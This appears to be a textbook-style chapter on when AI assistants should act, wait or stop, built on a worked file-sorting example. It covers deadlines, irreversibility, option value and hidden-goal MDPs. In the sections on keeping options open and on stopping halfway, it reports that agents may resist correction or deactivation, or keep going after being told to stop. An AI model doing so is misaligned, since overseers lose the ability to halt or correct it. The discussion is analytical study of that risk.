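With a constant delay cost and no deadline, the cut-offs stay the same however long the assistant has been watching. With a deadline, the cut-offs change as it approaches, because the assistant has less time left to learn something useful.

Backward induction finds the best rule by starting at the deadline and working towards the present. Suppose that, in the file example, the delay cost is again 1 and the assistant knows how many more moves it can watch before it must finish the job. With no moves left, it has to finish on whatever belief it has. With one move left, it compares finishing now with watching that move and then finishing. At net evidence of 0, finishing now has an expected loss of 50 and watching has a total of 34.3, so it should watch. At net evidence of 1, the figures are 33.3 and 34.3, so it should finish. Repeating this comparison for every belief gives each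 belief's value with one move left. The assistant can use those values to compare finishing and watching with two moves left, and so on back to the start.

| Moves left before the deadline | Net evidence needed to act | Belief when acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 80.0% |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 88.9% |
| 6 or more | 4 | 94.1% |

The threshold for acting falls as the deadline nears. At net evidence of 3, it would take four contrary moves for the other finish to become the better one. With two moves left, that can't happen, so the assistant might as well act.

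The table also applies to an assistant that has no deadline but looks only a few moves ahead. At every step, it behaves as if it had that many moves left. It would have to look six moves ahead to find the correct limit of 4.

With a deadline after ten moves, the best rule has a total expected cost of 21.1, compared with 16.5 without one. An assistant that kept its threshold at ±4 throughout would still be undecided after ten moves in 35 per cent of runs. If it then made its best guess, its total expected cost would be 22.3, so lowering the threshold as the deadline approaches saves only about 1. If it instead let the deadline pass, and an unfinished job had a loss of 100, the total would be 46.3, hardly better than guessing at the start. In this example, acting before the deadline matters far more than lowering the threshold at the right moments.

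Real deadlines are often uncertain. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (2007), Frazier and Yu studied a choice between two hypotheses when the decision-maker knows only the probability that the deadline will fall at each moment. They proved that the two thresholds move towards each other over time or stay where they are, and that they eventually meet if the deadline is certain to come. Their proof compares the same belief at two successive moments. Acting on that belief at the later moment adds exactly one step's delay cost. Continuing to watch adds at least that much, and usually more because the deadline is also one step closer, so watching becomes less attractive relative to acting.

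The result needs two conditions. First, while the deadline hasn't arrived, the chance that it is about to arrive must never fall. This holds for a fixed deadline and for many common distributions, including the normal, but not for a person who will either leave at noon or stay until the evening. Once noon has passed, the assistant has plenty of time, and its threshold may rise again. Second, the penalty for missing the deadline must be at least half the penalty for a wrong decision. If it is smaller, an undecided assistant may do better to let time run out, and the range of beliefs at which it keeps watching can widen as the deadline nears.

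Frazier and Yu also ran simulations in which each observation favored the correct answer with probability 0.55. When they made the deadline less certain while keeping its average the same, the thresholds moved closer together and began to fall earlier. They predicted that people with a poorer sense of time would answer sooner and make more mistakes. The course notes *Optimal Stopping* describe a similar pattern for someone selling an asset by a fixed date, who should accept a wider range of offers as the date approaches.

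If the chance of the final event is the same at every step, the threshold stays constant because nothing changes as time passes. *Applications. Markov Models*, another of Ferguson's chapters, includes a problem in which someone must assign a job before a deadline that is equally likely to arrive at any moment. The best rule is to accept the first processor whose value reaches a fixed level. In such problems, the risk of the event works much like an additional delay cost. Suppose that in the file example the delay cost is still 1, but there is a 5 per cent chance during each move that the person leaves, with a loss of 100 because the job remains undone. The best limit falls from 4 to 2, the same as for a constant delay cost of 5. If the principal might instead do something harmful and irreversible, the calculation also has to include what the assistant could have prevented.

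### Help that loses value as the person finishes alone

*Optimizing the Timing of Intelligent Suggestion in Virtual Reality* (Yu, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on help that becomes less useful as people get on with a task themselves. A program predicts which object a person is trying to select and, at some point, can highlight its best guess for them to accept with a click. An early suggestion saves more time but is more often wrong.

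Their cost model gives the expected time saved by a suggestion at time t:

gain(t) = q × benefit(t) − (1 − q) × cost(t)

Here q is the program's confidence in its guess. The benefit is the time the person would still have needed, minus the time they take to respond to the suggestion, multiplied by the chance that they use it. The benefit is zero if they would have finished by then anyway. The cost is the delay that a wrong suggestion causes.

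Yu and colleagues measured these quantities with 16 participants on two tasks. Without help, selecting a small object in a dense cluster took 3.2 seconds on average, and finding an object bearing a given text took 7.8 seconds. In the selection task, a wrong highlight caused almost no delay if it appeared within the first two seconds. But in the text task, their fitted curve puts the delay from a wrong pop-up at 0.6 seconds if it appeared at the start and nearly 5 seconds if it appeared after seven seconds.

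A suggestion has a positive gain when q exceeds cost / (cost + benefit). This is Horvitz's static threshold, except that cost and benefit now change over time. In the fitted curves for a text search of average length, the break-even confidence is about 30 per cent after two seconds, 75 per cent after five and 94 per cent after six, and soon after that no suggestion is worth making.

So the confidence needed to justify a suggestion rises with time in the virtual-reality tasks, whereas it falls under Frazier and Yu's deadline. If the program never makes a suggestion in the virtual-reality tasks, the person picks the object anyway, so the program can stay silent without penalty. But in the file example with a deadline, somebody has to finish the job, and the assistant must eventually choose on the evidence it has.

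The break-even level is only the point above which a suggestion is better than none. To find the best moment, Yu and colleagues simulated 30,000 trials for each task and looked for the single confidence threshold that saved the most time. That threshold was 0.47 for the selection task and 0.98 for the text task. Earlier researchers had chosen thresholds of 0.85 and about 0.5 for similar tasks, largely by judgement. In the simulations, the selection task saved 0.41 seconds per trial with the new threshold and 0.29 with the earlier one, while the text task saved 1.62 seconds with the new threshold and 0.45 with the earlier one.

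Tests with people supported the result for the text task. The analysis excluded four of the 26 new participants because they never used the suggestions in at least one task. In the text task, the remaining 22 were significantly faster with a threshold of 0.97 than with one of 0.50, and slowest with no suggestions. They also reported less mental workload with the 0.97 threshold than without suggestions. In the selection task, people were faster with suggestions at a compromise threshold of 0.64 than without suggestions, but speed did not differ significantly between the thresholds compared, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.81.

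These tests probably make late thresholds look better than they are. The suggestions came from a simulated predictor that was right exactly as often as its confidence implied, while real predictors may be overconfident. The analysis also left out trials in which the person finished before any suggestion appeared. In a follow-up on the text task with 12 participants and thresholds of 0.96 and 0.98, people finished first in 33 per cent of trials. The program waited too long in these trials, so a complete account of the cost of delay would include them.

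The follow-up compared a single threshold with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a method that improves decisions by trial and error. The trained policy could use how quickly confidence was rising, but the two policies did not differ significantly in speed or in how often people used the suggestions. Even a perfect policy, given each trial in advance, would have saved at most 0.18 seconds more than the single threshold. The simulated confidence followed a similar S-shaped curve in every trial, so its current level was already a good predictor of later levels.

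### When confidence alone is not enough

A single confidence threshold can do much worse when equally confident cases would develop differently with more time. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) showed this for language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question. After each paragraph, a separate stopping policy either lets the model continue or makes it answer immediately. More reasoning may improve the answer, but each token (a small unit of text) takes time and computation to generate.

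The counterexample has two equally likely cases. In both, the model has a very small chance ε of being right if it answers now. In the first, one more token would make the answer certainly correct. In the second, the model would generate a long string of tokens and then be certainly wrong. The best policy continues in the first case and stops in the second. A rule based only on the current chance of being right can't distinguish the cases, so it must either stop in both and earn almost no reward, or continue in both and incur the delay of the long failure in the second. As ε gets smaller, the factor by which the best policy outperforms the best threshold rule grows without limit. This is true even though the threshold rule uses the exact chance of being right, so better-calibrated confidence would not help.

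The two cases differ in both how they end and how long they take, so the counterexample does not separate the two causes. The file example can show the effect of time alone. Suppose half of all people move quickly, so each move costs 1 in delay, and half move slowly, so each move costs 10. Their moves are equally informative. At net evidence of 1, the assistant is 66.7 per cent confident about either kind of person, but it should keep watching the quick one and finish the job for the slow one. If it can tell them apart, it uses a threshold of 4 for quick people and 1 for slow people, and its average total cost is 29.9. If it must use one threshold for everyone, the best is 1, and the average total cost rises to 38.8.

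Ehab and colleagues trained their stopping policy to weigh accuracy against length directly. They compared it with a classifier of the same design that predicted whether the current answer was right and stopped at a fixed confidence. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, their policy averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy with 3,671 tokens, against 70.8 per cent with 4,272 tokens for the classifier. It cut the reasoning by 59 per cent on grade-school problems and by 7 per cent on olympiad-style ones, where further reasoning was more likely to help. With a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, their policy used fewer tokens than the classifier (2,189 against 2,417) but was also less accurate (82.7 per cent against 83.9).

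## Actions that cannot be undone

So far, the file example has assigned the same loss of 100 to wrongly removing the originals and wrongly keeping them. However, a person can still delete unwanted originals later but cannot recover a backup that has been removed.

An action is irreversible if it rules out choices that would otherwise have stayed open. This is different from being expensive. Renting a storage unit may be expensive, but the tenant can end the contract, while emptying a computer's recycle bin is free and often permanent. A cost known in advance makes an action as unattractive tomorrow as it is today, so it gives no reason to wait. Irreversibility does, because evidence that the action was wrong may arrive too late to correct it.

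Irreversibility comes in degrees. A stopping rule depends on the loss that remains after the best later correction. If a technician can restore a deleted file for a fee of 50, wrongly deleting it costs about 50, however valuable the file is.

### Unequal losses in the file example

Suppose that a wrong removal now carries a loss of 1,000, because the backup is gone for good. A wrong keep still carries a loss of 100, and each move of delay still adds 1. Horvitz's static threshold for preferring "remove" to "keep" becomes 1,000/1,100, or 90.9 per cent, which the assistant passes when net evidence reaches 4. Removing at that point has an expected loss of 58.8, while watching further and then deciding optimally has an expected loss of 16.5.

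The best rule is to remove when net evidence reaches 8, where removal is 99.6 per cent likely to be right, and to keep when it falls to −4, where keeping is 94.1 per cent likely to be right.

| Rule | Originals wrongly removed | Originals wrongly kept | Average moves | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at 4, keep at −4 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 10.6 | 42.9 |
| Remove at 8, keep at −4 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 16.8 | 21.8 |

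The percentages refer to people who wanted the opposite. Only the limit for removal has changed, so the extra caution mainly affects people who want removal. They wait almost 22 moves on average, compared with 12 for people who want their originals kept.

Suppose that wrongly keeping the originals costs only 10, because the person can easily delete them later. The assistant should then finish at once by keeping them, at an expected cost of 5. Removing them becomes better than keeping them only at net evidence of 7. To reach that level, the assistant must watch at least seven moves, at a cost of 7, and removing would then save only 2.2 compared with keeping. At higher levels of evidence, the delay still costs more than removal would save.

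The same reasoning can favour quick removal. If the assistant moves the originals to a recycle bin from which the person can easily restore them, the loss from a wrong removal might also be only 10. With both losses at 10, the best rule is to act after a single move, at a belief of 66.7 per cent, for a total expected loss of 4.3. The assistant has the same evidence available in all these cases, but it can act on much less of it when somebody can reverse a mistake.

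### The argument for waiting

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversibility should raise the standard for acting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered in 1974 whether to develop wild land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

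Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the land model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the planner learns the future benefits, represented by θ, between them. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in each period, with 1 for developed land and 0 for wild land. Development is permanent, so

value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1,θ)]

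value of preserving now = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}]

The maximum appears only in the second line, because only a planner who has preserved the land can still choose. An analyst who ignored the coming information would pick the option with the better average, and would value preservation at B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}. The difference between the two valuations of preservation is the quasi-option value:

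E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}

The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is never negative, because choosing after the information arrives is at least as good as choosing before. In the original file example, watching the first move lowers the expected loss by 16.7, which is that move's quasi-option value.

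The "quasi" distinguishes this quantity from an older notion of option value that depends on aversion to risk, though Fisher notes that economists often drop the prefix. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck drew a similar idea from finance. A firm that can build a factory now, or wait to see whether the price of its product rises, holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher argues that the value of this option to postpone equals the quasi-option value. The two are equal if an analyst who ignored the news about the price would still prefer to wait. If that analyst would prefer to build at once, the option to postpone is worth less than the quasi-option value, because the firm already has a better fallback than waiting.

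The argument for waiting has four premises: the action cannot be undone, more information is coming, that information could change the choice, and the chance to act will remain. As the file example showed, the argument is much weaker when somebody can undo the action. The other premises can also fail.

Waiting may not bring new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, assumes the opposite, that only an irreversible commitment brings new information, and shows that the case for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. An assistant faces a milder version of this problem when people can't tell whether they like a new filing system until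 they have moved their files into it, since watching them use the old one for longer would not help.

As in the file example, information has no value if it could not change the choice, and even information that could change it may not be worth the delay. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained from waiting.

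An assistant often can't assume that the chance to act will remain, because its principal keeps acting while it watches. That assumption does suit many business decisions. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) lists irreversibility and the ability to delay as two important characteristics of most investment.

### When better information does not favour caution

Even if all four premises hold, the prospect of better information doesn't always make it right to do less now. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) compared decision-makers who are equally uncertain today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision. He called one source of information better than another if anyone facing any decision would do at least as well with it.

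For an all-or-nothing irreversible choice, such as deleting a whole folder, better information can only favour waiting. Somebody who commits today can't use the information, so its quality doesn't change the value of committing, while the value of waiting rises or stays the same. A person who would wait for a poor source of information would therefore also wait for a better one.

The answer can change when the choice is how much to do. Let x be the amount chosen today, and let J(x, ξ) be the best expected result if the belief tomorrow is ξ. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of x, the derivative of J with respect to x. Better information makes the best x larger if this marginal value is a convex function of the belief (one that curves upwards), and smaller if it is concave. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise the best x and others lower it.

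In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways a little at a time. An extra acre left unpaved today has no further value if the planner would pave it tomorrow anyway. Otherwise, its value depends on how much more useful it is as a farm than as a highway. The marginal value of unpaved land is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function of the planner's belief, so it is convex in that belief. This convexity implies that the planner should pave less today if better information is coming, as intuition suggests.

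People who will soon learn how well their savings can be invested may save more or less as a result. Spending money is irreversible, which is a reason to save more until the information arrives. But better information also improves a saver's prospects, and someone with better prospects can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the balance depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly an extra unit of spending loses value as a person gets richer. Better information increases saving if this measure is below 1, has no effect if it is 1, and reduces saving if it is above 1. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later.

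Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied the use of a substance that may cause damage in the future. They found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under a restrictive condition, which is that a person's prudence (how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that better information favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but confirms that it does not when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

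Epstein's result for all-or-nothing choices applies directly to the file example. An assistant that decides how much of a fixed budget to spend before it knows its principal's goal is closer to the saver, so it can't assume that it should spend less now because better information is coming.

### When waiting closes options

Sometimes the principal is about to take an irreversible step, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong address, signing a contract or wiping a disc. An assistant that waits for better evidence keeps its own options open but lets the principal lose the chance to turn back.

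Economists have studied this conflict most closely in climate policy. A power company has reason to wait before installing filters because it can't recover the money if the damage from pollution turns out to be small. But it also has reason to act early because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the tension between emitting too little today to avoid irreversible damage and investing too little in pollution control to avoid wasting money. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, says the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". He reports that, in another of Kolstad's models, faster learning lowers early emissions if all the policy's costs are recoverable, but can raise or lower them if some are not.

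*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example of how finely balanced the decision can be. A policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of accumulated pollutant now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years this will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy because its expected benefit is $2.5 billion. But if society waits ten years, it can drop the policy if the damage turns out to be low.

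Pindyck compares what society saves on average by not committing to the policy now with the damage society avoids by adopting it now. The table gives both in billions of dollars, for the original case and three variations.

| Case | Saved by waiting | Damage avoided by acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1% a year instead of 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
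| Society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 per ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

Slower decay makes the pollution harder to undo, which strengthens the case for acting now. Being able to reverse most of the policy also strengthens that case, although in this example reversal is worthwhile only if society can recover more than 62.5 per cent of the cost. A wider range of possible damage favours waiting, even though the worst outcome is worse. Society would adopt the policy anyway if damage proved high, so waiting helps only if damage proves low, because society then avoids a policy it would have regretted.

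In Pindyck's 1998 models, society can act at any time, and more uncertainty always means acting later. In one example, an emissions policy is worth adopting once damage reaches $16 per ton without uncertainty, but not until it reaches $32 if the damage figure fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year. Pindyck explains that the policy commits society to all its future costs, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period.

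An assistant often faces the opposite situation, because its principal may do all the harm in a single step. Suppose again that a wrong removal carries a loss of 1,000 and a wrong keep carries a loss of 100. During each move, the person has a 5 per cent chance of starting a disc clean-up without realising that it will permanently delete the originals. The deletion does no harm if the person wanted the originals removed anyway. The assistant can prevent it by finishing as "keep", which puts the originals where the clean-up can't reach them.

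The rule that removes at 8 and keeps at −4 now has an expected loss of about 217, ten times as much as before. Among people who want their originals kept, about 41 per cent lose them to the clean-up while the assistant is still watching. The best rule is to finish as "keep" before the first move, with an expected loss of 50. Watching even one move would add an expected 26, with 1 from the delay and 25 from the risk of the clean-up. The assistant should therefore act with no evidence about the goal, even though it will be wrong half the time.

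If the person can also delete the originals later, so that wrongly keeping them means a loss of only 10, the expected loss from acting at once drops from 50 to 5. When the person may be about to do something irreversible, the assistant should therefore look for an easily reversible way to block it. For example, a mail program might hold a message for a minute before sending it. But blocking can itself be irreversible. If the assistant holds back a bid until the auction has closed, the person permanently loses the chance to buy the item. In such cases neither waiting nor intervening is the cautious default, and the assistant has to compare the expected losses, or ask first if there is time.

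### Keeping options open until the goal is known

In some jobs, watching the principal gives the assistant no clue to the goal, but the principal will eventually state it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed specification assistance game. Until the principal states the goal, the assistant has to act on its initial beliefs. Similarly, a ride-hailing driver without a passenger may wait where several likely customers would be easy to reach, and a restaurant prepares for a range of orders before its first guests arrive.

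Their model is a POMDP, a decision process with a hidden part, which here is the goal. Each possible goal is a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number for how well it serves that goal. Let R̄ be the average of these functions, weighted by the assistant's beliefs, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the principal reveals the goal at time t, and s₀, s₁ and so on are the states up to then, the expected value of the assistant's behaviour is

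(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

POWER(s) measures how well the assistant could do from state s if it knew the goal, averaged over all the goals it considers possible. The formula has two parts because the assistant learns the goal at time t. Before t, its behaviour can't depend on the true goal, so only the average reward counts. After t, it pursues the true goal as well as it can, and its success depends on which options are still open.

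In the theorem, the assistant's best policy balances immediate reward against flexibility, and the balance depends on when the principal will reveal the goal. If that is infinitely far away, the assistant does best by maximising the average reward. Only the ability to serve later goals matters if every state has the same average reward. If the assistant has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step, the game reduces to an ordinary decision problem with no hidden part. The reward for each state is then (1 − p) times its average reward plus p times the average of the best results achievable from it. In the file example, leaving the originals in place keeps both goals achievable, which matters more if the person is likely to state their wishes soon.

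Turner and colleagues used the theorem to evaluate an existing method, attainable utility preservation, in two gridworlds (small worlds made of squares). An agent trained with this method receives a reward for its task but loses reward when an action changes its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. The comparison agent maximised only the task reward. In one world, an agent could reach its target quickly by pushing a box into a corner, but could then never get the box out. In the other, it had to avoid bumping into a pacing human. Each agent acted for ten steps, and the researchers then calculated how well it could still do on a newly revealed goal.

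On 1,000 random goals, the option-preserving agent scored higher in 78 per cent of cases in the box world but in only 49 per cent in the world with the human. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the result was so much weaker with the human. When the revealed goal was to reach the target without the side effect, the option-preserving agent did much better in both worlds. They expected this because its method was designed to pass those tests. The agent also lost very little when the revealed goal was the exact opposite. The results support the scoring formula as a measure of side effects in worlds this small, but Turner and colleagues leave open whether the method is the best solution to the game.

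POWER measures the assistant's own ability to achieve goals, which may conflict with the principal's control over it. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it so it can keep pursuing its current objective. It might also move so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the agent's options open and avoid deactivation.

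Correcting an assistant may not undo the harm it has already done. In Turner's example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly, and the damage remains after they fix the specification. An assistant therefore needs to preserve options before its principal corrects it, without making itself harder to correct. For an assistant sorting files, this means making sure the person can still restore a file or cancel the job. Giving itself permanent access to the disc would make it better able to serve later goals, but could leave the person with less control.

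### Stopping halfway

The assistant in the file example has so far finished the job in a single act. Most real interventions take longer, and new evidence can arrive while they are under way. Suppose the assistant has started to remove the originals and has already deleted a fraction f of them. Assume first that the remaining fraction of the backup keeps the same fraction of its value. A person who wanted the originals kept then loses 1,000f if the assistant stops and 1,000 if it continues to the end. A person who wanted them removed loses 100 if it stops and nothing if it continues. Stopping is better when

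1,000(1 − f)(1 − b) > 100b

or, in other words, when the odds for removal are below 10(1 − f). Halfway through, the assistant should stop if its belief in removal falls below 83.3 per cent, and with nine tenths of the files deleted, only if it falls below 50 per cent. The same assistant should not have started until its belief reached 99.6 per cent. As the job proceeds, there is less left to save by stopping, so it takes stronger contrary evidence to justify stopping.

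If a backup with gaps is useless, the first deletion causes the full loss. A person who wanted to keep the originals has already lost 1,000, so stopping doesn't help them, and it leaves the job unfinished for someone who wanted the originals removed. With some tasks, stopping partway is even worse. If a transfer stops after taking money from one account but before paying it into another, it harms the customer whatever they wanted. So does a half-installed update that leaves a computer unable to start.

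An assistant should therefore raise any doubts before the first irreversible step. It should not begin by assuming that it can always stop later, because new evidence may come too late to change the choice. It can often arrange a task so that the reversible steps come first. When replacing a folder, for instance, it can copy the files and check the copies before it deletes anything, and continue to watch the person in the meantime. Database software uses a related method, the transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do.

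Harm from stopping halfway also gives an assistant that minimises expected loss a reason to continue after its principal has told it to stop. Designers can reduce this conflict by dividing a long task into stages that each end in a safe state. The principal can then halt the assistant between stages without causing that harm.

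## Assistance as a decision process with a hidden goal

In the file example, the only intervention is finishing the job, which ends the problem. An assistant that helps several times, perhaps with one original at a time, has to track changes to the files, because the person keeps sorting them between interventions.

The assistant's actions can also affect what it sees next. Suppose it moves a single original to the recycle bin. A person who wants the originals kept restores the file nine times in ten, and a person who wants them removed restores it one time in ten. Restoring the file therefore favors "keep" by a likelihood ratio of 9, and leaving it in the bin favors "remove" by the same ratio. Either response is stronger evidence than three ordinary moves that all point the same way, which have a combined ratio of 8.

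A Markov decision process, or MDP, can represent all of this. It models repeated choice, where every action earns a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) adapted this model to assistance by hiding only the principal's goal from the assistant.

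### The hidden-goal model

In a hidden-goal MDP, the principal and the assistant take turns, with one action per turn. The assistant can see the state of the world and everything the principal does. The table lists each part of the model and its counterpart in the file example.

| Part | Meaning | In the file example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Job open, finished as "keep", finished as "remove" |
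| G | Possible goals | Keep, remove |
| A | The principal's actions | A move pointing to removal, a move pointing to keeping |
| A′ | The assistant's actions | No-op, finish as "keep", finish as "remove" |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state, goal and action | The job stays open until the assistant finishes it |
| R | Reward for each action, given the state and goal | −1 for a no-op, −100 for a wrong finish, 0 for a right one |
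| π | The principal's policy: the probability of each action, given the state and goal | 2/3 for a move pointing to the true goal, 1/3 for the other |
| I_S, I_G | Starting probabilities of the states and goals | Job open; 1/2 for each goal |

The no-op is the assistant's action of doing nothing for one step. In the file example it is the same as watching one more move. The principal's policy π doesn't have to be a good one, but the assistant needs to know it in order to learn from what the principal does. After the principal takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

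new belief in g ∝ old belief in g × π(a | s, g)

where ∝ means that the assistant then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The assistant's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

If the assistant takes the first turn and the episode is long enough, the right-hand column of the table is exactly the stopping problem of the earlier sections. Other stopping problems fit in the same way, with the assistant having a no-op and one or more interventions, each of which ends the episode. The delayed specification games of the previous section are related, but in those games the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the principal states it.

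Interventions that don't end the episode may need less evidence. In the file example, the assistant needs a belief of 94.1 per cent because finishing gives up the chance to learn more. If an action brings an immediate gain or loss but otherwise leaves the future exactly as the no-op would, the assistant gives up nothing by taking it early, so Horvitz's static threshold, F / (F + M), is the right one.

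### Why the best policy is hard to compute

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve in time that grows moderately with the number of states. When the goal is hidden, a plan has to cover every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the episode's length.

There is probably no general way around this. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them.

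The proof turns the question of whether a logical statement is true into an assistance problem. Take the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)". The principal secretly picks one of the two clauses as its goal and sets x by tossing a coin. The assistant sees x and sets y, and gets a reward of 1 if the chosen clause is true and 0 otherwise. Setting y to the opposite of x always makes both clauses true, so the assistant's best expected reward is 1. If the statement were false, some coin tosses would leave at least one clause false whatever the assistant did, and its expected reward would be below 1. A fast method for finding the best assistance would therefore decide whether any such statement is true, however many variables it has, and that problem is PSPACE-complete.

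The result holds even if every action has a predictable effect on the world. For POMDPs in general, predictable effects reduce the difficulty to NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. They don't reduce the difficulty here because the principal's choices can still be random.

Fern and colleagues call the problems in their proof pathological because the principal's actions reveal practically nothing about its goal until it is too late. People usually reveal more, so good methods may exist for the problems assistants actually face.

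### When help does no harm

Fern and colleagues defined the helper-action MDP as an easier case. Every action of the principal has a matching helper action, such as opening a door that a person is about to open. If the matching action is acceptable for the principal's goal, the principal accepts the help and the assistant earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the principal ignores the help, without penalty. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so any other assistant's regret is the number of its offers that the principal rejects.

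The best policy is still PSPACE-complete to find if the world contains random events, but a very simple rule comes close to it. The assistant keeps a list of the goals it has not yet ruled out. At each step it offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by their starting probabilities. Its expected regret is at most the entropy of the starting probabilities,

H = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

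which is 1 for two equally likely goals and 3 for eight.

The proof shows that every rejected offer at least halves the total starting probability of the goals on the list. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of this total, the rejection rules all of them out. If it suited goals with less than half, so did the action the principal took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely acceptable action. Only the goals that the principal's action suits stay on the list. After n rejections, the goals on the list therefore have a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always among them, so its starting probability p(g) is at most 1/2ⁿ, and n is at most −log₂ p(g). The average of this limit over all goals, weighted by p(g), is the entropy.

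No rule can do much better in every case. Suppose a path forks three times and leads to eight equally likely destinations. The person is as likely to go left as right at each fork, so any assistant guesses wrong half the time, for an expected regret of 1.5. With |G| destinations, the expected regret is half of log₂ |G|. The simple rule's guarantee in such cases is log₂ |G|, twice as much, and Fern and colleagues left open whether this gap can be closed. They also showed that an assistant that doesn't know the starting probabilities can treat all goals as equally likely and never have more than log₂ |G| offers rejected, which means at most seven for 226 possible goals.

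These guarantees depend on a principal that always takes useful help and never acts against its own goal. In the file example, one move in three points to the wrong goal, so the assistant can never rule a goal out. The model also removes the question of timing, because a wrong offer carries no penalty and the assistant has no reason to hold back. That is reasonable for a door that somebody can walk past, but users in the Lumière studies took bad advice seriously and went off course.

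### QMDP, a shortcut that waits too long

When wrong help does harm, the assistant has to weigh the no-op against its other actions. One of the quickest ways to do this is QMDP, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995. For each possible goal g, let Q_g(s, a) be the expected total reward if the assistant takes action a now and then acts as well as possible, knowing that the goal is g. QMDP scores each action by the average over the assistant's beliefs,

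score(a) = Σ Q_g(s, a) × belief in g

and picks the action with the highest score. The assistant needs to solve only one ordinary MDP per goal, and it can do so in advance. The shortcut lies in the words "knowing that the goal is g". *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes the idea as treating all uncertainty about the state as if it would disappear after a single step.

In the file example, a wrong finish has a loss of 100 and each move of delay has a loss of 1. Finishing as "remove" has an expected loss of 100(1 − b), which QMDP calculates correctly because nothing happens afterwards. For the no-op, QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after one more move and then finish correctly, so the only loss is the 1 for delay. The assistant therefore watches as long as its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent. Its belief is 98.5 per cent at net evidence of 6 and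 99.2 per cent at 7, so it finishes the job at 7.

The best limit is 4, with a total expected loss of 16.5. With a limit of 7, the assistant is wrong in only 0.8 per cent of runs, but it watches 20.7 moves on average, and the total expected loss rises to 21.4. Setting the limit too high adds more loss when the penalty for delay is larger.

| Delay cost per move | Best limit | Total cost | QMDP's limit | Total cost |
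|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16.5 | 7 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 25.1 | 6 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 38.0 | 5 | 73.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 43.3 | 4 | 111.8 |

If the delay cost is 5 or 10, the assistant would do better to finish at random before the first move, which gives an expected loss of 50.

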